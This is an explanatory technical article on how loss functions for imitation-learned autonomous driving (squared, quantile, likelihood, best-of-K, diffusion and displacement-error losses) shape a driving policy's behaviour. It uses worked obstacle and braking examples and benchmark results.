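# Loss functions for imitation-learned driving and whether they reflect good driving

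## How a car learns to drive from recorded human driving

In imitation learning, engineers record people driving and train a neural network to do what the person did in each recorded situation. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest version of this the dominant approach to training autonomous vehicles. An optimiser adjusts the network to minimise a single number, the loss, which usually measures how far the network's output is from the human's. The network therefore gets better at whatever the loss measures, but matching a recording closely may or may not amount to good driving.

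The training data consists of logs, which are recorded drives containing the sensor data and the path the human driver took. The trained model, called the policy, takes in sensor data and outputs either control commands (steering, throttle, brake) or a plan, meaning the intended path for the next few seconds as timed positions called waypoints. The car that the policy drives is called the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other road users.

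*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives an example of how recorded driving becomes training data. NVIDIA's engineers cut drives into 20-second clips and take several samples from each. In each sample, the input is two seconds of camera images and vehicle motion, and the right answer is the path the human drove over roughly the next six seconds. That path consists of 64 waypoints, a tenth of a second apart. The full dataset contains 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries.

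Behaviour cloning is supervised training of a policy to reproduce the human driver's action in each logged situation. The examples show how much room to give a cyclist, so nobody has to write a rule for it. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute imitation's popularity in industry to plentiful data, little need for hand-labelling, and smoother driving than hand-written rules produce.

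### What training minimises and what the operator wants

In symbols, behaviour cloning looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell(\pi(s),\,a)\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of logs, $s$ is a situation from it, $a$ is what the human did there, and $\pi(s)$ is what the policy would do. The error function $\ell$ measures how far $\pi(s)$ is from $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over logged situations. For example, Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small policy in a simulator with an $\ell$ that adds up the errors in throttle, brake and steering twenty times for every second of driving.

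An operator who puts the car on the road wants something else, which Li and colleagues write as a return to make as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The symbol $\tau$ stands for a whole drive, from its first moment to its last, $T$. At each moment, the policy picks an action $a_t$, and $P$ describes how the world responds. The reward $r$ scores each moment for safety, progress and comfort, and $J$ is the average total score over the drives that this policy would produce.

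The formulas differ in what they measure and in the situations over which they measure it.

A plain imitation loss $\ell$ has no collision term, so it penalizes a plan that runs through a cyclist only for its distance from the human's path. The reward $r$ measures how good the driving is, but training cannot use it from the start because the logs don't contain it. They record what the driver did, not how good it was or what the driver was weighing up. *Alpamayo-R1* therefore describes the imitative objective as "only a proxy for the true training goal", which is whatever reward the human was pursuing.

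When the policy drives, it meets situations produced by its own actions rather than the human's. An average over $\mathcal{D}$ weights situations by how often human drivers (or, in Kieto's case, mostly a simulator's autopilot) encountered them. Those proportions can be lopsided. Kieto balanced the recordings between left turns, right turns and going straight, but 89% of the training samples still showed straight driving and only 2% showed any braking, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording getting to a junction and away from it. $J$ has different proportions and also includes situations that $\mathcal{D}$ may lack entirely. If the policy drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it then sees the street from a position where a competent driver seldom goes. This difference between training and driving is called covariate shift, and it is one reason why Kieto does not accept a low loss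 on held-out logs as sufficient evidence that a policy can drive.

A training method can fix either difference without fixing the other. Adding a penalty for plans that overlap another car changes what the loss measures, but the situations still come from the logs. Letting the policy drive in a simulator changes the situations, but if it is then scored on closeness to the human path, the loss still measures imitation. Karkus and colleagues make a similar separation when they classify training methods. They treat the source of the actions and the way the world's response is produced separately from whether the objective is imitation, reward or a mixture. Anyone judging a developer's claim to have gone "beyond imitation" can ask which of the two differences the method addresses.

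### Open loop and closed loop

A policy runs open loop when its decisions don't affect what it sees next. It is like a learner driver who watches a film shot through another car's windscreen and calls out "brake" or "left a bit", while an instructor marks each call against what the real driver did. The film continues unchanged however bad the calls are. In closed loop, the learner has the wheel, so braking late leaves the car closer to the one in front, and the next decision has to start from there. One closed-loop drive by a policy, usually in simulation, is called a rollout.

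Behaviour cloning is open-loop training, which *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) defines as training in which the agent takes no actions and learns passively from the expert's states and actions. Tests can also be open loop or closed loop. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, compares a test on replayed recordings to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". That comparison is about the other road users, but a simulator can make them repeat their recorded paths and still let the tested car move freely. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may drive into it. Such a test is closed loop in the sense used here, though weaker than one in which the traffic reacts.

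Six test beds come up repeatedly in research on driving objectives, and they differ mainly in how far they close the loop.

- CARLA is an open-source simulator with computer-drawn towns, where a policy drives in closed loop and its score depends on things like how much of the route it completes and which infractions it commits.
- nuPlan is a large planning benchmark built on real drives. Li and colleagues describe three modes: open loop, closed loop with replayed traffic, and closed loop with traffic that reacts according to a simple car-following model.
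- NAVSIM takes a real logged situation, has the policy commit to one short plan, and gives the plan a rule-based score from 0 to 100 (PDMS) for collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. The policy never gets to respond to the results of its plan, so NAVSIM falls somewhere between open and closed loop.
- HUGSIM is a real-time, photo-realistic closed-loop simulator, among those that *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on closed-loop driving in reconstructed scenes, cites.
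- AlpaSim, from NVIDIA, rebuilds a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene and renders new camera views when the policy leaves the recorded path.
- Waymo's open dataset for end-to-end driving, which *SimWAM* (2026) cites under its short name WOD-E2E, collects challenging and rare situations. Its rater feedback score (RFS) measures in open loop how closely a plan matches alternatives that human raters graded from 0 to 10.

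### From ALVINN to end-to-end planners

Neural networks have been used to steer vehicles since at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a shallow network that followed a road from camera images and laser range data. In 2016 a group at NVIDIA trained a deep network, later known as PilotNet, to steer from camera images. According to Kieto, the group had already recognised covariate shift, and added artificially shifted and rotated views to the training data so that the network would learn to steer back on course.

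The best-known negative result came two years later, from Waymo. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on 30 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. They simplified the task by giving the network a top-down drawing of the scene instead of raw camera images, and by using a separate controller to turn its planned path into steering and acceleration. Pure imitation was still not enough. When a vehicle was parked at the side of a narrow street, the policy would get stuck or hit it, even though there was room to edge past. Because the drawing and the controller handled much of the perception and control, errors in those areas are unlikely to explain the failure. Bansal et al. got a usable policy by adding synthetic mistakes to the data and penalties for bad driving to the loss.

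Planners since then have mostly improved in what they can take in and what they can produce. Many are end-to-end, meaning that one trained system turns sensor data into a plan. Early networks produced a single action or path. According to Li and colleagues, later ones represent several possible manoeuvres at once, using mixtures of probability distributions or diffusion models, the technique behind image generators. The newest planners build on models that handle language as well as images. One of these, Alpamayo-R1, writes a short explanation of what it is about to do and why before it produces a path.

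According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the British company Wayve made its first demonstration with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward, rather than imitation. The car learned to drive in a day, with a safety driver occasionally correcting it.

### What developers train on in 2026

Developers commonly train a driving model by imitation first, then add another objective. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, an announcement from 2026, describes most training recipes for autonomous vehicles as open-loop. Alpamayo-R1, one of the company's own models, adds reinforcement learning after two stages of imitation. It first learned to produce paths by imitation, then learned to produce explanations by imitating labelled ones. The reward in the reinforcement learning stage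 depends on the quality of the explanation, whether the path agrees with it, and the path's collisions, jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) and distance from the human's path, so imitation is still part of the objective. The driving situations in this stage also still come from logs, so the stage changes the training objective far more than the situations the model is trained on.

NVIDIA's later models keep the reinforcement stage. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes Alpamayo 1.5 as R1's architecture plus reinforcement fine-tuning that aligns the explanation with the action, and NVIDIA has also post-trained the 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super with reinforcement learning. A separate tool, AlpaGym, addresses the other difference between the two formulas by letting a policy drive inside AlpaSim during training, so that each braking or steering choice affects what happens next. In its guide,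 NVIDIA recommends starting with a simple reward that combines progress with penalties for safety-critical failures, and presents the procedure as a way to improve a policy already trained open-loop.

Tesla's public documents put more weight on imitation. Tesla's *Article 39*, which explains why the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does not fit the international rules for driver assistance, says that the network at the core of the system learns to imitate high-quality, safe human driving. It lists collision avoidance, safe distances and obedience to traffic rules among the "natural emergent properties" of that learning. But Tesla also uses reinforcement learning. The release notes for version 14.3.7, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), begin with an upgrade to that stage of training and credit it with improvements in a wide variety of scenarios, though they give no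 figures. Since Tesla keeps investing in this stage, it presumably finds that imitation alone does not produce everything it wants.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the largest step away from human recordings. The policy (the "Driver") trains by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards and penalties for its actions, and a second model (the "Critic") evaluates driving quality. The Critic also flags poor driving on real driverless trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives to those moments and trains on them. The company says it once relied heavily on manual driving data, but its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds that data. The post also reports more than a ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but this is weak evidence for any one training objective because the crash record also depends on a separate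 onboard validation layer that checks every path the policy proposes.

Imitation on its own remains competitive, at least in research. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) presents an open camera-only policy that learned to drive purely by imitating people, using about 1,800 hours of public data and less than a day of training on a single eight-GPU machine. KE:SAI reports that the policy, which has 68 million parameters, beats both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, although Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters and went through reinforcement fine-tuning. About seven hours of the policy's training data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. The group attributes its results largely to the choice of error function and to which inputs the network receives at each stage.

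## Choosing the error function and what each one makes the policy aim for

The formula for behaviour cloning does not specify the error function $\ell$. The choice matters because the logs contain several different actions for what looks like the same situation, and the error function determines which output scores best against all of them. The actions vary because drivers differ and because they react to things that the policy's sensors miss. If every driver did the same thing in a given situation, the choice would hardly matter, since any sensible error function is smallest when the policy copies that one action.

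Two invented scenes make the differences concrete. In the first, an obstacle stands in the lane, and 60% of drivers pass 1.5 m to the left of its centre while 40% pass 1.5 m to the right. In the second, 30% of drivers brake firmly, at 4 m/s², and 70% do not brake. With unlimited data and perfect training, a policy would end up with these outputs:

| Loss | What the best policy outputs | Obstacle | Braking |
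|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 0.3 m left, into the obstacle | 1.2 m/s² |
| Absolute error | Median | 1.5 m left | 0 |
| 80% quantile loss | 80th percentile | 1.5 m left | 4 m/s² |
| Gaussian likelihood | Mean and spread | 0.3 m left, spread 1.5 m | 1.2 m/s², spread 1.8 |
| Mixture likelihood, token cross-entropy | Probability of each option | 60% left, 40% right | 30% brake, 70% do not |
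| Best of two plans | One plan per option, no probabilities | One plan on each side | One plan at 0, one at 4 m/s² |
| Diffusion, flow matching | Random draws at human frequencies | Left in 60% of draws | 4 m/s² in 30% of draws |

At the obstacle, both groups of drivers are right, so the policy only has to commit to one side. The braking scene is harder because the 30% who braked may have seen a child behind a parked van that the policy cannot detect. If so, each occasion has a right answer, but the policy lacks the information to determine it.

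### Mean, median and percentile

Squared error charges $(\hat a-a)^2$ when the policy outputs $\hat a$ and the driver did $a$. Counting left as positive, the average charge at the obstacle is

$$0.6\,(\hat a-1.5)^2+0.4\,(\hat a+1.5)^2 ,$$

which is smallest at the mean, $0.6\times1.5-0.4\times1.5=0.3$. The average loss there is 2.16. A policy that always passed 1.5 m to the left, as most drivers do, would score 3.6, so training pushes the policy away from a safe path and into the obstacle. More data does not help, because 0.3 m really is the minimum. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) calls this the mode-averaging problem and counts two influential early end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, among the regression methods that have it.

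The braking average is no better. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a hazard 15 m ahead stops in 12.5 m if it brakes at 4 m/s², but at the average of 1.2 m/s² it reaches the hazard still travelling at 8 m/s. If there is no hazard, the gentle braking is merely unnecessary.

Absolute error, $|\hat a-a|$, makes the policy aim for the median instead. Moving the output slightly to the left reduces the error for every driver further left and raises it equally for every driver further right, so the total error is lowest when half the drivers are on each side. At the obstacle, the policy therefore moves the full 1.5 m left. In the braking scene, it doesn't brake, because most drivers didn't.

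The median's good result at the obstacle is fragile. The average absolute error is 1.2 m for the safe left pass and 1.5 m for driving straight at the centre, which is a small difference for a network to learn from. If the drivers had split evenly, every position between the two sides, including the obstacle itself, would have had the same average error.

Papers use "L2" for two different losses, so it helps to check which one a paper means. It can be squared distance, which makes the policy aim for the mean, or plain distance, which is used in displacement error and behaves like absolute error when the options lie along a line. The common Huber loss is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones. If it switches at 0.1 m, the policy's best answer at the obstacle is 1.43 m left, close to the median.

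A quantile loss charges different rates for errors in the two directions:

$$\ell_q(\hat a,a)=\begin{cases} q\,(a-\hat a) & \text{if } \hat a<a\\ (1-q)\,(\hat a-a) & \text{if } \hat a\ge a.\end{cases}$$

With $q=0.8$, each unit of too little braking adds four times as much loss as a unit of too much. Never braking then has an average loss of 0.96 and always braking at 4 m/s² has 0.56, so the best policy brakes, even though this is unnecessary in the 70% of cases where the human did not. The policy brakes whenever the share of drivers who brake exceeds $1-q$, so a designer can use $q$ to set how much needless braking to accept to avoid a missed stop. $q$ has no such meaning at the obstacle, where a 20% quantile would send the car to the right.

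### An asymmetric loss for braking

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, put a quantile loss of this kind into a driving model called DIVA. During training, DIVA's steering and pedal commands pass through a mathematical model of the car, and the loss compares the resulting motion with the expert's. The group's reason for abandoning a symmetric loss was late braking. In a braking situation the car either stops or carries on, and the median switches from one to the other only when more than half of the comparable recordings show a stop. Their replacement is

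$$\ell_\kappa(e)=\big(1+\kappa\,\iota\,\mathbb{I}[e>0]\big)\,|e| .$$

The error $e$ is positive when the simulated car is ahead of the expert or faster, and $\mathbb{I}[e>0]$ equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The switch $\iota$ is 1 in braking situations and 0 elsewhere. With $\kappa=3$, the loss weights being too fast four times as heavily as being too slow, so the 20th percentile of the expert's speed minimizes it. The car therefore stops once the probability of a stop exceeds $1/(2+\kappa)=0.2$. In the braking scene, where 30% of drivers brake, minimizing DIVA's loss would give 4 m/s², the same as the 80% quantile of braking.

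The switch applies this caution only when the car is moving and at least one of two conditions holds. The first is that the expert's data shows a flagged hazard, or braking for one, within the next two seconds while the planned speed indicates a stop. The second is that an emergency brake occurs within half a second. Otherwise, the loss stays symmetric.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues retrained DIVA with a symmetric loss ($\kappa=0$) and tested both versions on 52 difficult routes in the CARLA simulator. The asymmetric version had a driving score of 69.3 and successfully completed 19 routes (36.5%), while the symmetric one scored 65.0 and completed 14 (26.9%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in driving score runs from 12.4 points in favour of the asymmetric loss to 3.9 against it, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

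On logged data, the symmetric version did better, with a speed error over two seconds of 1.003 m/s against 1.110 m/s for the asymmetric version. This is expected, because the asymmetric loss deliberately gives up some closeness to the recordings. But a team choosing by offline speed error would have rejected the version that drove better in this test.

### Predicting probabilities instead of one action

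The losses so far train the network to predict a single number for what the driver does. With a likelihood loss, the network instead outputs a probability distribution over actions. The loss is $-\log p(a)$, where $a$ is the driver's action, so it is low when the network gives that action a high probability.

The simplest version outputs a Gaussian, a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$:

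$$-\log p(a)=\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma+\text{constant}.$$

The best $\mu$ is again the mean, so the peak of the curve is 0.3 m to the left, on the obstacle. The network also predicts a large spread, about 1.5 m, which is at least a sign that something is wrong. Sampling from the curve doesn't solve the problem, because about half the samples would land within a metre of the obstacle's centre, and in the braking scene a quarter would be accelerations.

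A mixture of several bell curves fixes the shape:

$$p(a)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathcal N(a;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2).$$

With two components, the best fit puts one on each side of the obstacle, with weights 0.6 and 0.4.

Another way to represent several options is to divide motion into a fixed list of small steps, called tokens, and predict the next one as a language model predicts the next word. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, use this method at Waymo. Each token stands for a small displacement seen from above, and the model predicts the ego vehicle and other road users together, eight in all:

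$$p_\theta(A_1,\dots,A_T\mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{m=1}^{M}p_\theta\big(a_t^m\mid A_{<t},S\big).$$

Here $S$ is the scene, $a_t^m$ is the token of road user $m$ at time $t$, and $A_{<t}$ is the actions of all road users before time $t$. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the logged tokens. It is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies of human actions.

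Even a perfect model has some loss, because it cannot predict with certainty which option a particular driver will take. The minimum loss is about 0.67 for the obstacle and 0.61 for the braking decision (using natural logarithms). Cross-entropy also doesn't account for the distance between tokens. For a given probability on the driver's token, the loss is the same whether the model favoured the neighbouring token or one on the far side of the road. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the coarseness of tokens may help, because hiding fine precision may limit how far small errors compound.

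### Turning probabilities into a plan

A car can follow only one plan at a time, so a rule has to turn the predicted probability distribution into a single plan. Averaging produces the 0.3 m path again. Taking the most likely option always sends the car left in the first scene, which is fine, but it also means the car never brakes in the second scene, which may be a problem. Sampling sends the car left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time in the first scene, and makes it brake 30% of the time in the second.

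A policy that samples its actions matches how often humans take each action, but not their reasons for taking it. Suppose the 30% braked because they saw a hazard that the policy cannot detect. The policy's braking is then unrelated to the hazard, so it fails to brake in 70% of the cases where it should and brakes in 30% of the cases where it need not. Always choosing the most likely action is worse for safety, because the policy then misses every hazard of this kind.

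A better rule for the braking scene is to brake whenever the predicted probability of braking exceeds a threshold such as 0.2. At 0.2, this gives the same answer as the 80% quantile loss, but the designer can later change the threshold without retraining the network, which a quantile loss would require.

Choosing the most likely output can also select the less common manoeuvre. Suppose 60% of drivers pass on the left, spread evenly over three neighbouring tokens, while the 40% who pass on the right all fall into one token. The most likely token is on the right, although most drivers went left. The same problem can arise in a mixture when one component is much narrower than another. Grouping similar samples before choosing avoids it, and Waymo's scaling study samples many futures and clusters them.

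A policy that replans by drawing a fresh sample several times a second could also switch sides on the way to the obstacle. The danger lasts until the car has moved clearly to one side, say left, because nearly all comparable recordings then continue left and the choice is no longer ambiguous.

### Best-of-K regression

Many current planners produce several plans at once and correct only the closest. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, a method that leads several public benchmarks, give the loss as

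$$\mathcal L_{\text{traj}}=\min_i\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\hat\tau_{i,t}-\tau^*_t\big\|_1 ,$$

where $\hat\tau_{i,t}$ is waypoint $t$ of plan $i$ and $\tau^*_t$ is the human's waypoint. With one plan this is ordinary absolute error. With two, one plan can settle on each side of the obstacle, and whichever side a driver took, the closest plan matches exactly. The loss falls to zero without any averaging.

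In the braking scene, the loss is zero when one plan brakes at 4 m/s² and another does not brake, but it does not teach the policy which one to use or reflect that 70% of drivers carried on. A third plan could drive straight into the obstacle without increasing the loss, because it is never the closest plan and so is never corrected.

NTR adds a term that pushes the two most similar plans apart, which keeps the plans from all settling on the same manoeuvre. The term doesn't account for obstacles, so plans that differ can still be unsafe. A separate scorer, trained on rule-based sub-scores such as collisions and progress, then picks the plan to drive. Li, Sun and colleagues block the scorer's training signal from adjusting the plans' coordinates directly, so a bad score trains the scorer to avoid a plan but does not move the plan away from the obstacle.

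The choice among proposed plans also matters for two other planners, DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the plans both proposed on NAVSIM's training scenes. Of DiffusionDrive's plans, 16.6% failed the collision check and 15.8% left the drivable area, compared with 8.4% and 8.9% of MeanFuser's. Training a new scorer for DiffusionDrive, with the planner itself unchanged, raised its NAVSIM score from 88.1 to 89.5, so its proposals already included better plans than the ones it had been choosing.

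A planner can be trained with one loss to choose the right kind of plan and with another to get the plan's exact shape right. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) tests these losses separately and together on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. All versions also had a loss that ranks safe plans above unsafe ones. Adding only a classification loss, which favours the group of plans most like the expert's, gave an average displacement error of 0.90 m and a collision rate of 0.22%. Adding only a regression loss on the plan's shape gave a lower collision rate, 0.15%, but a higher displacement error, 1.10 m, because the planner often picked the wrong group. Adding both losses gave a displacement error of 0.71 m and a collision rate of 0.07%.

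### Diffusion and flow matching

Diffusion models learn to produce plans by removing noise. During training, an algorithm takes a recorded plan, adds random noise of varying strength, and has the network recover the original. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion*, use a noising step of the form

$$\tilde\tau=\sqrt{\beta}\;\tau^*+\sqrt{1-\beta}\;\epsilon ,$$

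where $\tau^*$ holds the recorded positions, $\tilde\tau$ is the noisy plan, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\beta$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. A common training loss is the squared error between the network's guess and $\tau^*$.

This looks like the loss that led the car into the obstacle, and the best guess is again a mean, but only of the plans that could have produced this particular noisy version. Suppose the noisy plan passes 0.5 m to the left (leaving out the rescaling by $\sqrt{\beta}$). If the noise has a spread of 3 m, the noisy plan could have come from either side, and the best guess is about 0.4 m left. If the spread is 0.5 m, a right-hand pass would almost never produce this noisy plan, so the best guess is 1.5 m left. To make a plan, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. The early guesses are near the average, and the later ones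 settle on one side.

Flow matching reaches a similar result with a simpler target. It draws a straight line from a noise sample $\epsilon$ to the recorded plan $a$ and trains the network to predict the direction of travel at each point $x_s=(1-s)\epsilon+s\,a$ on it:

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|v_\theta(x_s,s)-(a-\epsilon)\big\|^2 .$$

Following the learned directions from fresh noise produces a new plan.

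KE:SAI, whose imitation-trained policy uses flow matching, describes the method as "mode-seeking instead of mean-seeking". Each draw does give a single option, but not always the most common one. A perfectly trained model passes the obstacle on the right in 40% of draws and brakes in 30%, so it has all the drawbacks that sampling has in the braking scene.

Several planners start from typical human plans, called anchors, instead of pure noise. *DiffusionDrive* (Liao, 2025) introduced this approach as truncated diffusion, which needs fewer denoising steps. Wu and colleagues get their anchors by clustering expert drives, then refine each anchor into one candidate. How often a manoeuvre appears among the candidates then no longer reflects how often people chose it, so the planner needs a scorer, as best-of-K does. They also keep the unrefined anchors as candidates, because refinement can worsen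 a plan that was already good for an easy scene.

Details of the objective can matter as much as the type of loss. For example, adding independent noise to every waypoint produces zigzag plans, so Wu and colleagues smooth the noise along the path. *Unleashing the Potential of Diffusion Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in road tests and large-scale experiments with real vehicle data that planning performance depends significantly on the diffusion loss space, the quantity whose error is measured during training.

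### Does modelling the whole distribution improve driving?

The most careful comparison is *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* by Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026). They trained the same network either to output one plan by regression or to sample plans by diffusion, and tested both versions in closed loop on 220 short CARLA routes. They also varied the output format, using either ordinary timed waypoints or a path of points at fixed distances with a separate speed.

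| | Success rate | Wrong-path failures | Wrong-speed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, timed waypoints | 51.7% | 0.185 | 0.505 |
| Regression, path and speed | 57.4% | 0.055 | 0.447 |
| Diffusion, timed waypoints | 56.2% | 0.147 | 0.391 |
| Diffusion, path and speed | 59.4% | 0.094 | 0.423 |

Changing the output format helped regression about as much as switching to diffusion did. This may be because timed waypoints combine path and speed. In the braking scene, drivers who brake and drivers who don't are in different places two seconds later, but they follow the same path, so averaging their paths does no harm. Predicting speed separately would not fix squared error at the obstacle, though, because the paths there differ. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise treats the choice of output as part of the objective, and warns that a pure point-by-point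 L2 loss on trajectories can mislead.

Diffusion's advantage depended on the amount of data. Regression did slightly better with small training sets. Beyond about 8,000 training scenes, regression's gains slowed, while diffusion kept improving up to the largest set that Holtz and colleagues tried. The expert in these recordings was a rule-based program. Human drivers probably vary more, which would make regression's averaging more harmful.

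*Diffusion-2BC* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale. In a toy task with several separate correct answers, squared-error cloning missed by an average distance of 4.02, and diffusion-based methods by 0.61 to 0.68. In CARLA, the squared-error policy never completed all its routes consistently, while plain diffusion did after 300 passes through the training data. A policy trained with a hybrid loss, which adds regression to diffusion, was the first to finish every test drive without an infraction, after 150 passes. The tests covered only ten random routes per model in each of three training runs, but the result suggests that adding some regression to diffusion does not necessarily bring back the averaging.

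### What the leading planners use

As of 2026, few leading planners regress a single path with squared error. Most generate several plans and choose one, though their generators are trained in different ways.

NTR combines best-of-K absolute error, the term that spreads plans apart, and a scoring loss. It reaches 94.1 on NAVSIM, where the human drivers' own paths score 94.8. It builds on DrivoR (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026, *Driving on Registers*), which also generates plans with one decoder and scores them with another. *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses separate losses for generating and selecting plans, and scores 93.8. DiffusionDrive and its successors use anchored diffusion with a scorer. DIVA's planner, which follows the earlier TF++, predicts a probability for each of several discrete target-speed classes, so it does not have to average braking with not braking.

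*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on NAVSIM and on the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM without supervision from human trajectories. A teacher policy first learns through reinforcement learning in simulated worlds built from real driving logs, and a camera-only planner then learns from the teacher's trajectories. This second step is still imitation, so whoever trains the planner must still choose how to measure its distance from those trajectories.

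## What distance from the human path charges for and what it misses

Most driving losses start from the distance between planned and logged positions. A designer can find out what such a loss encourages by calculating how heavily it penalises particular behaviours.

KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) compares two plans against a drive logged at a steady 100 km/h. One stays in its lane and slows safely to 70 km/h. The other keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 m to the right, off the road. The safe plan has an average displacement error of 18.75 m, and the dangerous one has an error of 0.90 m.

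A car driving 30 km/h slower than the human falls another 8.33 m behind the logged position every second. In a four-second plan with a waypoint every half second, the average waypoint is at 2.25 s, so the car is 18.75 m behind on average (8.33 × 2.25). The swerve takes the car at most 1.8 m from the logged position, and 0.9 m on average. The loss is therefore 21 times as large for slowing down as for leaving the road, and driving just 1.4 km/h too slowly gives the same loss as the swerve. A simplified NAVSIM score, which includes a check for leaving the road, ranks the plans correctly, giving 0.70 to slowing down and 0 to the swerve.

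### Pricing a loss before training on it

The same arithmetic works for any behaviour that a designer can write down as waypoints. In the braking scene from the previous section, a car travels at 10 m/s towards a hazard 15 m ahead. Suppose the human brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after 12.5 m. With the same eight waypoints, these are the prices of three other plans:

| Plan | Result | Average error |
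|---|---|---|
| Brake harder and stop 5 m earlier | Safe stop | 3.6 m |
| Brake half a second late | Hits the hazard at 4.5 m/s | 3.4 m |
| Do not brake | Hits the hazard at 10 m/s | 11.9 m |

The late stop ends in a crash, yet it is slightly cheaper than the early one.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a stricter test, designed for reinforcement learning rewards. The auditor picks a bad drive, a middling one and a good one, then finds the odds at which a gamble between the bad and good drives has the same expected score as the middling drive. The auditor can then compare those odds with the risk that people would accept.

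For a displacement loss, the middling drive might be 1 m/s too slow throughout, giving a loss of 2.25 m. The good drive matches the human exactly and has zero loss, while the bad drive fails to brake for the hazard and has a loss of 11.9 m. A policy that always drives 1 m/s too slowly therefore has the same average loss as one that drives into the hazard 19% of the time (2.25 / 11.9) and copies the human perfectly the rest of the time, though nobody would accept that risk on the road.

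### Equal distances with unequal results

Average displacement error is

$$\text{ADE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\hat p_t-p^*_t\big\| ,$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the planned position at waypoint $t$ and $p^*_t$ is the logged one. Other vehicles, kerbs and traffic lights affect this number only through the path that the human chose around them.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of a car that can merge left or right on a motorway. Both merges can have the same error even if one lane is empty and the other has a car in it. Road edges cause a similar problem. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that its planner occasionally put waypoints slightly outside the road when trained on absolute error alone, and that the loss was least sensitive to the edges on narrow roads.

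*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often departures from the human path are dangerous. People compared each plan with the human's path in 151 difficult scenes from Waymo's end-to-end dataset and judged whether the plan added a threat. An automated system and human reviewers then confirmed the threats. The planner with the lowest displacement error over five seconds, 2.44 m, added a threat in 65% of scenes. The one with the highest error, 2.62 m, did so in 51%. With only three planners and such similar errors, the reversed order is weak evidence by itself. The individual scenes are more informative, because deviations of similar size included both safe alternatives and severe collision risks.

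One partial fix is to split the error into a lateral part, to the side of the human's path, and a longitudinal part, ahead of or behind the human. In DIVA, Wang and colleagues weight lateral position error twice as heavily as longitudinal error. Waymo's rater feedback score, introduced in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), allows four times as much longitudinal error as lateral. Three seconds into a plan, the tolerances are 4 m longitudinally and 1 m laterally at speeds above about 40 km/h, and half that at walking pace.

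In the example at 100 km/h, weighting lateral error four times as heavily as longitudinal error would still give a penalty of 4.7 m for slowing down and 0.9 m for leaving the road. The ratio would have to be about 21 to one to make the two penalties equal. But such a ratio would do harm in the braking scene, where the dangerous error is entirely longitudinal, because it would make the penalty for failing to stop very small. It would also penalize moving 1.8 m sideways into an empty lane as much as moving the same distance into a ditch.

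*DriveMLP* (2026) divides its deviations by the distance the expert covered, since the same control error moves a fast car further. This makes motorway and city errors more comparable, but it reduces the penalties for slowing down and swerving by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 21.

### One path for all acceptable ones

A log contains only one driver's choice. Suppose the human overtook a cyclist at 10 m/s, but the policy plans to wait behind at 5 m/s. Many driving instructors would accept either, yet the cautious plan's average error is at least 11 m, nearly as much as that of driving into the hazard without braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore warns against treating a logged trajectory as universally optimal.

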